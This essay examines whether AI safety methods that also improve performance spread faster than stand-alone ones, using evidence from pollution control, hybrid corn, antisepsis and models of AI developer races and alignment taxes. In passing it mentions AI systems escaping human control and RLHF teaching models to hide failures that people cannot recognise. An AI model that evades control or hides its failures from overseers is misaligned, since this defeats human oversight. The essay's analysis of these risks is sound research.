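# Do safety methods spread faster when they also improve performance? Evidence from pollution control and AI

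## The question and the terms it needs

Safety methods are the techniques and equipment that firms use to reduce the harm their products and processes do to other people. A *bundled safety method* also gives the firm using it a gain in cost, speed or quality, while a *stand-alone safety method* gives no such gain. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that researchers should look for bundled methods because firms will adopt them out of self-interest. Pollution control offers a long record for checking this claim about how technologies spread.

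Oil storage tanks are a simple example of this choice. Crude oil gives off methane and other vapors in a tank at atmospheric pressure, and operators vent, burn or recover them (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2016). Operators burn the vapors in an enclosed combustor, and the best models destroy at least 99% of them, according to *Vapor Recovery Units* (EPA, 2016), a presentation on the equipment. To recover the vapors, operators install a compressor that draws them off the tank and sends them to a sales pipeline or to gas-powered equipment on site. EPA assumes in the same presentation that this cuts emissions by 95%, because the compressor is down for maintenance 5% of the time, and expects substantial returns where the operator has a buyer. Both machines eliminate nearly all the methane emissions, but the combustor turns the methane into carbon dioxide, and only the compressor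 earns the operator money.

Hart Energy, a trade publisher, reports that operators commonly flare tank vapor instead of recovering it with a compressor, even at sites already connected to gas pipelines. The article looks sponsored, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is plausible. A recovery unit needs reliable electricity and a steady supply of vapor, and its payback time depends on the price of gas. The 2016 presentation suggests a combustor once the vapor falls below 10,000 to 20,000 cubic feet a day, though the exact threshold varies by company. Whether a method is "bundled" therefore depends on who is using it and where, since the same compressor is bundled at a large site and stand-alone at a small one.

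AI developers make comparable choices in deciding how to train, test and monitor a model, and the people who fund safety research have to guess which methods developers will use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by AI researchers from around the world, acknowledges that developing better tools for managing risk does little by itself to promote best practice. It raises the concern that some AI incidents will persist even though established practice could prevent them. If private gain speeds adoption a great deal, a funder might reasonably prefer a bundled method to a somewhat more protective one that developers ignore. If the effect is small, that preference sacrifices protection for little extra adoption.

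### Externalities, adoption and types of control

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the firm has little reason to count it. The economist Arthur Pigou's example was factory smoke. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that no definition is universally accepted, but they define externalities as uncompensated costs to third parties that market prices do not reflect. They list catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a possible case, because private developers capture the gains while everyone, including future generations, bears the risk. A bundled method gives the firm another reason to reduce the harm without removing the externality.

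*Adoption* is one firm's decision to use a method, such as an oil company's decision to fit a recovery unit. *Diffusion* is the spread of the method across firms over time, such as a rise in the share of oil companies with recovery units from a tenth to a half over a decade. A survey from one year shows how many firms have adopted a method, but not how quickly it spread, because a method may be common only because it has been available for a long time.

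Pollution researchers also sort controls by where they sit in the plant. An *end-of-pipe control*, such as the combustor, cleans up pollution after the plant has made it and leaves production unchanged. A *process-integrated control* changes production itself so that it makes less pollution, often by using less fuel or material, as when a cement maker rebuilds a kiln to burn less coal per ton. Process-integrated controls are only a rough stand-in for bundled methods in the data. They often save money, but redesigning a process can also raise a firm's costs, and an add-on like the recovery unit can be profitable.

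### The alignment tax

In AI research, *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. The *alignment tax*, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination, or do research that lowers it.

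In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) split the cost into parts. He was writing about OpenAI's models, particularly InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that the company had trained further to follow instructions.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned model scores less, the difference is the tax on that task. Leike preferred to express it as computing cost: how much more computation does the aligned model need, while running, to get back to Z? If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Counting only the three extra answers gives 30%.)

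A *development tax* is the effort and money spent on aligning a model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for the people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this tax does not grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller burden for a large developer.

A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time needed to turn a raw model into one that is aligned enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse code and data.

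Each of these discourages adoption in a different way. Customers pay less for a weaker model, managers hesitate over a large development budget, and each day of delay loses sales to people who would have bought the unaligned version. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can switch easily. The same tax matters far less for a model that does alignment research inside a laboratory and doesn't compete in a market. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget, even a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11%.

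*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an extreme example of the incentive. Building nothing more advanced than the AI of 2010 would be quite safe, but many developers would refuse because they would have to give up so much. Technical papers often use the term more narrowly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which concerns models that reason step by step before answering, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. If performance stays level or rises, the tax is zero. This definition leaves out money and delay, and it doesn't distinguish a method that improves performance from one that leaves it unchanged.

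### Whether the tax can be negative

A *negative alignment tax* occurs when a safety method makes the system more capable or cheaper. Leike mentions in passing that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. The forum LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax treats zero tax as the best case, since developers would then have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the same forum, builds a research strategy on the possibility of a negative tax. It argues that if alignment makes a system better, competition will force even developers who don't care about alignment to adopt it. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

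One commenter replied that the tax can't fall below zero. People who rate a model's answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they rewarded helpfulness alone, the commenter argued, the model would probably become more capable still, so the safety part of the method reduces capability even if the method as a whole increases it. The post's side answered that RLHF inherently improves both safety and capability. Neither side had run the experiment, but the commenter was right to compare the method with the nearest version that leaves out safety. Another commenter argued that money a laboratory spends on alignment is still a tax if the laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability.

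A critic also questioned whether RLHF makes models safer. RLHF teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, and the critic argued that this covers up the failures people can't recognize. The post's defenders pointed out that without such training, models would more readily explain how to make weapons, which is a different harm, so both sides could be right.

The most useful comment distinguished two meanings of "negative tax" that the post had conflated. The first is that safety work improves AI products on average. The second is that the nearest safe version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the nearest dangerous one. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety work makes every chatbot 5% more useful, but a powerful system that reliably stays under human control takes two years longer to build than one that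 doesn't. Safety work then improves products on average, but the dangerous system is still built first. Those defending the post accepted the distinction. Evidence about the adoption of particular methods bears mostly on the first meaning, and it would be a mistake to take it as reassurance about the second.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version that assumes safety and capability each correspond to a fixed direction in the space of a model's internal activity. Training moves the model's state a limited distance B. If α is the angle between the two directions, a move aimed purely at safety increases safety by B and changes capability by B·cos α. The model therefore loses B/2 in capability when α is 120° and gains B/2 when α is 60°. Young's tax rate for a single capability is cos²α, which is 0.25 in both cases because squaring removes the sign. The rate measures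 how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether the entanglement helps, which depends on the sign of cos α. Young treats the favorable case separately, as a "negative tax".

### The ideal test and what spoils it

To settle whether safety methods spread faster when they also improve performance, a researcher would take two methods with the same safety effect but different private gains, make both available to similar firms under the same regulation, and record which firms adopt each one and when. The private gain would have to be measured against the firm's best alternative, for the reason the second commenter gave.

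Economists usually analyze such records with a *hazard model*, which estimates the hazard, or the chance that a firm that has not yet adopted a method will do so in a given year. If 10 of 100 firms adopt in the first year and 18 of the remaining 90 in the next, the hazard rises from 10% to 20%, while total adoption reaches 28%. A bundled method might spread sooner than a stand-alone one, with a higher hazard early on, but end up at the same level of total adoption.

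No known study has applied this test to AI safety methods. Existing comparisons tend to resemble one made by Leike. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, while its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. The comparison also concerns customers choosing a product, not developers choosing a safety method.

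Regulation is the most obvious problem for real comparisons. Federal air rules require some tank operators to log data showing that they control their emissions, and an operator who has to comply may fit a combustor that earns nothing. Stand-alone methods then spread almost as if they were profitable. Policy can also create the private gain. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025) cites solar power as a precedent for safe AI because its cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. But it credits policy support for part of that fall, so we can't tell from the spread of solar panels what private gain would have done alone. The Porter hypothesis, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, goes further and holds that well-designed environmental standards trigger innovation worth more than the cost of compliance.

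Ease of use is harder to separate from performance, because methods that improve a product often also fit existing practice. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way of making models safer by adding synthetic text to the data they first learn from. It argues that adoption is likely partly because the method has only a small effect on capability and partly because developers need no new algorithm. If the method spread, it would be hard to tell how much each of these had contributed. The recovery unit differs in that its projected returns are good, but it needs power and a pipeline connection.

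People tend to decide what counts as a "safety method" after they know how it turned out. A technique that began as safety research may become ordinary engineering once everyone uses it, and then it drops off the list of safety successes. Techniques that only improve performance can also be labelled as safety methods. One of the ten examples of alignment as a competitive advantage in AE Studio's post is a technique in which a model generates and recombines candidate answers to planning problems. The post describes a higher success rate, but no reduction in harm to anyone outside the transaction. A list that includes such cases will show bundled methods spreading quickly whether or not they do. A commenter on the post noted that companies could likewise collect safety subsidies by misdescribing their capabilities work. Researchers can avoid this labelling problem by settling the list of methods,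 and the evidence that each one reduces harm, before they look at adoption.

### How far the pollution comparison goes

Pollution and AI risk involve the same basic incentive. A driller deciding whether to buy a combustor and an AI developer deciding whether to slow down for safety both weigh their own money against harm to other people. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which collects risks from earlier classifications, compares profit-focused AI developers to the fossil fuel industry because both are willing to let others bear the harm they cause.

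Safety effects are easier to measure in pollution control than in AI. The EPA estimates a tank's emissions after an operator installs a recovery unit by multiplying the earlier emissions by 0.05, so a tank that vented a million cubic feet of methane a year would vent 50,000. Nobody can make this kind of estimate for the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such events inherently speculative, and they find the damage hard to value even for everyday harms such as leaks of personal data. The ideal test needs "the same safety effect", which pollution researchers can check but AI researchers mostly have to assume.

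Tank emissions also recur, so a regulator who sets the wrong limit can see the result and revise it. A catastrophe might happen once, with no smaller cases beforehand to learn from. Pollution regulators have also had decades to build inspection and reporting, while Faivre and Cen describe the tools for auditing AI as still at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who must either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence while the risk grows.

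Private gain probably matters more to the spread of safety methods in AI than in pollution control, because AI is less regulated. Environmental rules make firms adopt stand-alone controls they would never have bought otherwise, which narrows the difference in adoption that a study of pollution can find between those controls and methods that also improve performance. Using private gain to spread safety methods in AI is complicated by how poorly safety is measured. A developer can confirm within days that a method makes a model faster, but may never be able to confirm that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

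## How a performance gain changes the decision to adopt

A firm adopts a safety method when it expects to be better off with the method than without it. In a simple version of that decision, s is the value that the firm itself gets from the extra safety, such as fewer injured workers or fewer angry customers. The performance gain is g, the penalty the firm expects if it doesn't adopt is r, and the cost of adopting is c. The firm adopts when

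s + g + r ≥ c

A stand-alone method has g = 0. Under this rule, preventing harm to outsiders affects the firm's decision only if its managers care about that harm, which raises s, or a regulator makes them care, which raises r.

Suppose 100 firms have costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and s is 1 for all of them. With no performance gain and no penalty, only the 10 firms with costs of 1 or less adopt. A performance gain of 4 raises the number to 50. A penalty of 9 makes all 100 adopt, whether or not the method improves performance.

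| Expected penalty (r) | Adopters with no gain | Adopters with a gain of 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

So bundling should matter most where rules are weak, but that prediction depends partly on the even spread of costs. Suppose the costs ran from 6 to 8. With no penalty, a gain of 4 would persuade no firms, because s + g would reach only 5. With a penalty of 3, all 100 firms would adopt with the same gain, and none would adopt without the gain. In both examples, strict rules make the gain irrelevant, but under weak rules it matters only if it is large enough to make adoption worthwhile for some firms.

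Costs usually fall as a method matures. If c falls by 1 a year for every firm in the original example, the stand-alone method takes four years to reach the 50 adopters that the bundled method has at the start. Every firm adopts the bundled method by year five and the stand-alone method by year nine, so the performance gain speeds up adoption but doesn't change how many firms eventually adopt. If costs stopped falling after three years, the bundled method would stay at 80 adopters and the stand-alone method at 40, so the gain would also raise the final number of adopters.

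### When it pays to wait

A firm may put off a purchase that would already pay for itself. In *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, a study of pollution controls at American coal-fired power plants, Popp (2006) sets two conditions for adoption. The equipment's lifetime profits, discounted to the present, must at least cover its price, and the plant must not expect to do better by buying later, when the equipment may be cheaper or more effective.

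Suppose there is no interest, and a machine that lasts 20 years costs 10 this year and 8 next year. A firm that gains 3 a year from the machine buys now, because waiting would save 2 but give up 3. A firm that gains 1 a year would earn back twice the price by buying now, but it waits because waiting saves 2 and gives up only 1. A performance gain therefore makes the purchase worthwhile and delay more expensive.

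Popp found that expected technical progress delayed adoption, although regulation mattered much more. AI safety methods also improve quickly, which gives developers a reason to wait. But a power plant may have to keep the equipment it installs this year for decades, while an AI developer can often change a training method with its next model, so expected progress should probably delay AI developers less.

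Popp also describes the *rank effect*, in which the firms that benefit most adopt first and others follow as the technology improves. In the example above, adoption rises steadily by ten firms a year because costs are evenly spread. If most firms had costs near the middle of the range, adoption would start slowly, speed up and then level off, producing the S-shaped curve researchers usually see.

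### Profit and what firms can observe

The classic evidence that profit speeds diffusion comes from farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied why farmers in some parts of the United States took up hybrid seed much earlier and faster than farmers elsewhere. He fitted a logistic curve to each area's record:

share of corn planted with hybrid seed = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the ceiling that use approaches, b is the slope, and a sets when the spread begins. An area takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling if b = 1 per year, and about 8.8 years if b = 0.5.

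Griliches attributed much of the regional difference in how fast hybrid corn spread, and in the share of acreage it eventually reached, to how much more farmers earned by switching. The date adoption began also depended on suppliers, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and went first to the areas where they expected to make money. *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (Griliches, 1960) again attributed the geographic differences in use to differences in profitability.

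The economist Edwin Mansfield reached a similar conclusion about industry in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), a study of how twelve innovations spread in four industries. In his model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation when it is more profitable and when more competitors already use it, and less likely when it requires a large investment. The model fit the data well.

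Both studies support the idea that a larger g speeds adoption. Neither compares two safety methods, and in both cases the buyer received most of the benefit. Neither explains how buyers learn what a technology is worth. Griliches later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a curve in which time drives adoption, and that in an appendix to his thesis he had tried making adoption depend directly on profitability.

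Sutch challenges the standard account of hybrid corn in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. He argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led later adopters to switch, and that better varieties then kept adoption going. If he is right, a smooth adoption curve can hide a sudden change in what farmers believed or in what the seed was worth to them.

Safety methods have a particular problem because their benefit is often an event that doesn't happen. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (2002) called such methods *preventive innovations*. He wrote that they require action now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and that they spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. Rogers was writing about preventing addiction, but firms face the same difficulty.

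Suppose a method halves the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and an accident costs the firm 100. The method is worth an average of 1 a year to the firm, which is the value of s in the earlier example. The firm would struggle to learn this from experience. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if it uses the method and an 82% chance if it doesn't, so ten years without an accident would give its managers almost no evidence that the method works. A performance gain of 4 would show up in the first year's accounts.

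Firms act on their estimate of s, so they may reject a safety method that would pay for itself. A bundled method avoids this problem because the firm can adopt it for g alone. Better evidence about accidents would also help by bringing the firm's estimate of s closer to the true value.

### Anesthesia and antisepsis

Nineteenth-century surgery is a popular illustration of these ideas. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) contrasts the rapid spread of anesthesia with the slow spread of antisepsis. William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846. Surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December, and almost every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anesthesia within seven years. In 1867, Joseph Lister published his method of killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid, but it took a generation to become routine.

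Gawande, a surgeon, explains the difference by pointing out that pain was visible and immediate, while infection appeared well after the operation. Anesthesia also made the surgeon's work calmer, while carbolic acid burned his hands. In terms of the threshold rule, anesthesia had a large g for surgeons and antisepsis had a negative one. Gawande doesn't think money or complexity explains the difference, since lower death rates would have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did, and ether was also difficult to administer.

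Historians agree that antisepsis met resistance in Britain, but they give the resisters more credit. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, argues that Lister's critics had very good reasons for doubt, given what surgeons knew at the time. Lister kept changing his dressings and techniques, which critics took as a sign that the earlier versions were defective. One leading surgeon in Leeds reported that his colleagues had tried the method and given it up because it didn't work, but another Leeds surgeon contradicted him. Many surgeons were choosing among versions of the method, so it's hard to say when any of them adopted it.

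The testimony about dirty coats is also poor evidence that surgeons had rejected Lister's method. Gawande uses a surgeon's memory of colleagues operating in coats stiff with old blood two decades after Lister's first papers. *The 'New World of Surgery'*, a history of emotion in British surgery, treats a similar recollection by the Scottish surgeon Alexander Ogston with caution. Clean clothing belonged to the later doctrine of asepsis, which aims to keep germs out of the operation altogether, and Lister and many of his followers were at first ambivalent or even hostile towards it.

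American surgeons seem to have adopted Lister's antiseptic methods only in part. For *The Present State of Opinion on Antiseptic Surgery in the United States* (1882), Andrews asked about practice in Chicago, Philadelphia and New York. He concluded that most American surgeons approved of the main principles but didn't follow all of Lister's procedures. Andrews had tried Lister's carbolic putty and tinfoil, found them inconvenient and replaced them with his own methods. This fits the threshold rule fairly well, since surgeons kept the principle but made it easier to apply.

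*Farmer to industrialist* (Schlich, 2013) describes how surgeons in the German-speaking countries accepted antisepsis rapidly and emphatically. Carbolic acid presumably burned their hands too, so the surgeon's discomfort can't explain why British surgeons were slower to accept it.

Anesthesia spread fast, but unevenly. Skey's *Results of the Use of Chloroform in 9000 Cases* (1851) covers a single London hospital. Yet in *On the Use of Ether and the Perchloride of Formyle, or Chloroform*, a letter from Paris in December 1847, a visiting Philadelphia doctor complained that surgeons at home still doubted ether while Europeans welcomed it. He was relying on American newspapers, so this is only an impression.

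The comparison also falls well short of the ideal test, which needs two methods with the same safety effect. Anesthesia mainly relieved pain and made longer operations possible, and an imprecise dose of chloroform could kill. Antisepsis protected the surgeon's own patient, who was part of the transaction. The case makes it plausible that convenience for users speeds adoption, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference in adoption speed came from convenience and how much from doubts about whether antisepsis worked.

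### Races between developers

A firm's decision also depends on what its rivals do. For example, two AI developers might each be considering a safety method that costs 2 and saves the adopter 3 in accidents. The method also makes the product slower, so if only one developer adopts it, customers worth 3 move to the other. If both adopted, each would gain 1. But a developer that adopted alone would lose 2, and one whose rival had adopted would gain 3 by not adopting and only 1 by adopting, so neither adopts.

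Now suppose the method makes the product faster. If only one developer adopts it, customers worth 3 switch to that developer, which gains 4 in total while the other loses 3. Both developers therefore adopt, even though neither cares what happens to the other. The main competitive argument for bundled methods is that they reward the first adopter, whereas costly methods penalize it.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a more extreme race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Safety research takes time, so the alignment tax is a delay. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs at the moment of deployment are:

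- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of a working AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, I is the cost of deploying it, and D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. Since both players suffer D, it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

With invented values of π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 100, players race to deploy once V passes 20, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V is above 120. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a player deploys despite expecting to lose by it. Raising D to 1,000 extends the region to 1,020 without deterring any player from deploying.

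A bundled method would raise π without a delay. If π rose to 0.8 for both players, with D back at 100, the region would shrink to values of V between 12.5 and 37.5. The players would deploy at a lower value than before, because a system that is more likely to work is more worth racing for, but they would deploy in fewer situations where they expected to lose. If only one player had the safer method, that player would deploy at any value of V, because it would see its rival's system as the greater danger. Tan calls this added motive the "saviour premium".

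All of this assumes that the other player will deploy anyway. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a player could avoid D by waiting, and a larger D would deter deployment. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can last when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Real developers are probably between these cases, since they can influence but not control each other's plans.

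Ordinary competition doesn't always lead slower firms to adopt. In Mansfield's model, each new adopter makes the remaining firms more likely to follow. But Popp cites two later studies in which the remaining firms became less likely to adopt as more firms did. The researchers attributed this to advantages that early adopters had already taken. A safety method that also improves performance could therefore spread quickly among the leading firms and then slow down.

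### Who captures the gain

The company that adopts a method may not be the one that benefits from it. In the example of 100 firms, suppose a safety method produces a gain of 4 but each firm has to pass half of it on to its customers. Each firm's own g is then 2, and 30 firms adopt instead of 50. This matters in AI because developers sell access to their models to other companies, which build products with them.

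Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. One example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency would then suffer the damage to its reputation. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β

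where n is the effective amount of safety training data. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces that penalty. With a = 2, b = 8 and β = 0.5, the cost is 4 with 16 data points, 3 with 64 and 2.5 with 256. Each halving of the penalty takes four times as much data.

The provider and the firms can both pay for data. A firm's own data fits its needs better, so Tsoy discounts the provider's data by raising it to a power ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points are worth 100 of a firm's own, but they help every firm. The provider invests first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then decide how much data to add and, after that, how much to produce.

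The provider may underinvest because it pays for the data before it negotiates the fee, and the fee gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider has half of the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and the firms pay by subscription and still add their own data. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit.

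The provider's shortfall doesn't make the product less safe when firms add their own safety work, because each firm has a target level of safety and makes up the difference. But many firms then pay separately for work the provider could have done once. When the provider invests enough that firms add nothing, its decision sets the final level of safety, and a provider with less bargaining power chooses a lower level.

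Downstream firms have the opposite tendency. A firm that cuts its accident costs can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. With ten firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a firm gains four times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If β is 1, each firm aims for twice the level of safety that would maximize industry profit. More competitors can still lower each firm's safety target, because each firm then has a smaller business to protect.

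Companies can invest more in safety than is best for industry profit and still not invest enough. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' benefit from the products to company profits, but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. The model also excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that extra safety investment never makes the AI less useful. Companies benefit from that investment only by avoiding reputational damage and penalties, which belong to s and r. The model therefore helps explain who pays for safety, but it can't compare bundled methods with stand-alone ones.

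Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never reduce investment, though strict ones may cut profits enough to drive companies out. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, however, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak standard can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the specialist who builds on a general-purpose developer's technology. In their model, the developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialist then builds on the result, and the two share the revenue.

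In their basic example, with no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds, the developer can contribute nothing and the specialist will still have to reach 0.4. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so it comes out slightly ahead. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist pays for all of it.

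The two models disagree because they describe the downstream company differently. In Tsoy's model, the company adds whatever safety is needed to reach a fixed target, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In the other model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so when the developer does less, the total falls until the standard prevents a further drop. Which model is closer to practice probably depends on the safety problem. A company can write its own rules for how a chatbot handles legal advice, but it may be unable to make up for a basic flaw in the model it bought.

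Laufer and colleagues also allow safety and performance to affect each other's costs. In their "complementary" case, investing in one makes the other cheaper, which is close to what a bundled method does. Even then, weak regulation that applies only to the specialist can backfire. A performance gain gives both companies a reason to invest in safety, but the developer can still leave part of the work to the specialist.

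Standards for both companies work better in the basic example. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. Each was willing to invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the standards ensure that both do. When safety and performance are strongly complementary, these standards may no longer raise both companies' profits, because the market already gives them good reason to invest in the two together.

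## What tests of the Porter hypothesis found

In the rule s + g + r ≥ c, a firm's performance gain (g) and its expected penalty for not adopting (r) are independent. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that they are connected, because strict regulation can push firms to find gains they would otherwise miss. According to Resources' *Environmental Policy as Industrial Policy*, he suggested in a 1991 essay, *America's Green Strategy*, that there was no real conflict between environmental protection and competitiveness. He was challenging the view of virtually all economists, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), who had assumed that pollution rules reduce profits because a firm would already be doing anything profitable.

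Porter and van der Linde (1995) set out the full argument in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, where they described pollution as wasted resources. A factory that discharges a chemical has usually paid for it without turning it into a product, and must then pay again to store and dispose of it. Cutting pollution should therefore often cut costs.

Porter and van der Linde gave five reasons why a rule might lead a firm to savings it had missed. A rule can show a firm where it is likely wasting resources, and reporting requirements can make managers measure what they discharge. Regulation also makes environmental investment less risky, puts pressure on complacent organizations, and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by putting off their own investment. They admitted that the savings don't always cover the cost, especially early on, and that regulation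 is still needed when they don't.

In one of their cases, Dow Chemical had to close the ponds where it evaporated wastewater from scrubbing acid gas with caustic soda. It began scrubbing the gas with water first, which reduced its use of caustic soda and let it reuse some of the waste. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in under six weeks.

The Robbins Company, a jewelry maker, faced closure for violating its discharge permits. It could have built a treatment plant for about $500,000. Instead it spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its plating water, which saved over $115,000 a year. The permits forced Robbins to act, but the savings gave it a good reason to choose the process-integrated control over the end-of-pipe one.

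Porter and van der Linde also cite a broader study of 29 chemical plants by INFORM, an environmental research organization. Of 181 changes the plants had made to reduce waste, only one raised net costs. But the study covered only changes that plants had made, so it left out projects that managers had rejected as too expensive.

### Why firms might miss a profit

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, objected to Porter that firms would normally have adopted a cleaner process already if it were more profitable. Suppose a firm can earn 12 with a dirty process or 10 with a clean one. A ban on the dirty process costs it 2. If the clean process earned 13, the firm would have chosen it without the ban. Palmer and colleagues accepted that rules sometimes save firms money, but considered such cases exceptional.

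They also thought that selected cases proved little, because the United States had hundreds of thousands of regulated firms and it would be hard not to find some that had benefited. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that they heard from officials at Dow and three other firms in Porter and van der Linde's examples that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall. Nationally, firms, governments and others spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion.

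The $2 billion estimate of savings may be too low. A manager who buys a cleaner, more efficient boiler has to decide how much of the price counts as pollution control, and savings from a redesigned process are easy to overlook. But the true savings would have to be more than fifty times the estimate to cover the cost, which seems very unlikely.

Economists have since proposed several reasons why a firm might pass up a profitable investment. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which managers are *present-biased*, meaning they give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Suppose an investment costs 10 now and brings in 15 later, and the manager values anything in the future at 60% of its full amount. Investing today looks like a loss of 1, because 60% of 15 is only 9. Investing next year looks like a gain of 3, because both the cost and the benefit are still in the future. The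 manager therefore plans to invest next year, but when that year comes, puts it off again for the same reason. A rule that requires the investment now makes the firm 5 better off.

Private information inside the firm can have a similar effect. Plant managers know what a cleaner technology costs, and they may exaggerate it to get a bigger budget or easier targets. In another model in the review, regulation reduces how much managers can extract this way. If complying with a rule costs the firm 3 but reduces what its managers extract by 4, its owners gain 1.

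In other theories, each firm is already doing the best it can on its own, but a rule can still leave them all better off. One reason is that research has *spillovers* when rivals can copy the results. Suppose each of two firms could spend 5 to develop a cleaner process worth 4 to itself and 4 to its rival. Neither would do it alone, but if a rule made both do it, each would spend 5 and receive 8. Another reason is *coordination failure*. All the firms in a market might earn more by selling greener products, but none wants to move first. A minimum standard makes them switch together.

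These explanations have different implications for bundled methods. A present-biased manager passes up methods that would pay for themselves, so a larger performance gain may not get a method adopted. Spillovers discourage a firm from paying to develop a method, but not from adopting one that someone else has developed.

Popp offered a way to reconcile the success stories with the national figures. Returns to research are very uneven, so a few projects can make large profits while the average project loses money. Suppose a rule makes ten firms spend 10 each on research. One firm earns 60 from its research and the other nine earn 2 each. Together the ten firms lose 22, but a case study of the winner would show a profit of 50.

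### Regulation and innovation

Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, complained that nobody had stated the Porter hypothesis precisely, and split it into three claims. The *weak* version is that regulation spurs innovation, whether or not the innovation is worth its cost. The *strong* version is that regulation improves firms' overall performance. The *narrow* version is that flexible rules, which set a goal and let firms decide how to reach it, spur more innovation than prescriptive ones.

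To examine the link between regulation and innovation, Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to around 1990. In simplified form, they estimated

log(R&D) = β₁ log(value added) + β₂ log(government R&D) + β₃ log(last year's pollution-control spending) + industry effect + year effect

R&D is the industry's own spending on research and development. Value added accounts for the industry's size. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as some always doing more research than others. The year effect removes changes that affect every industry, such as a new tax credit.

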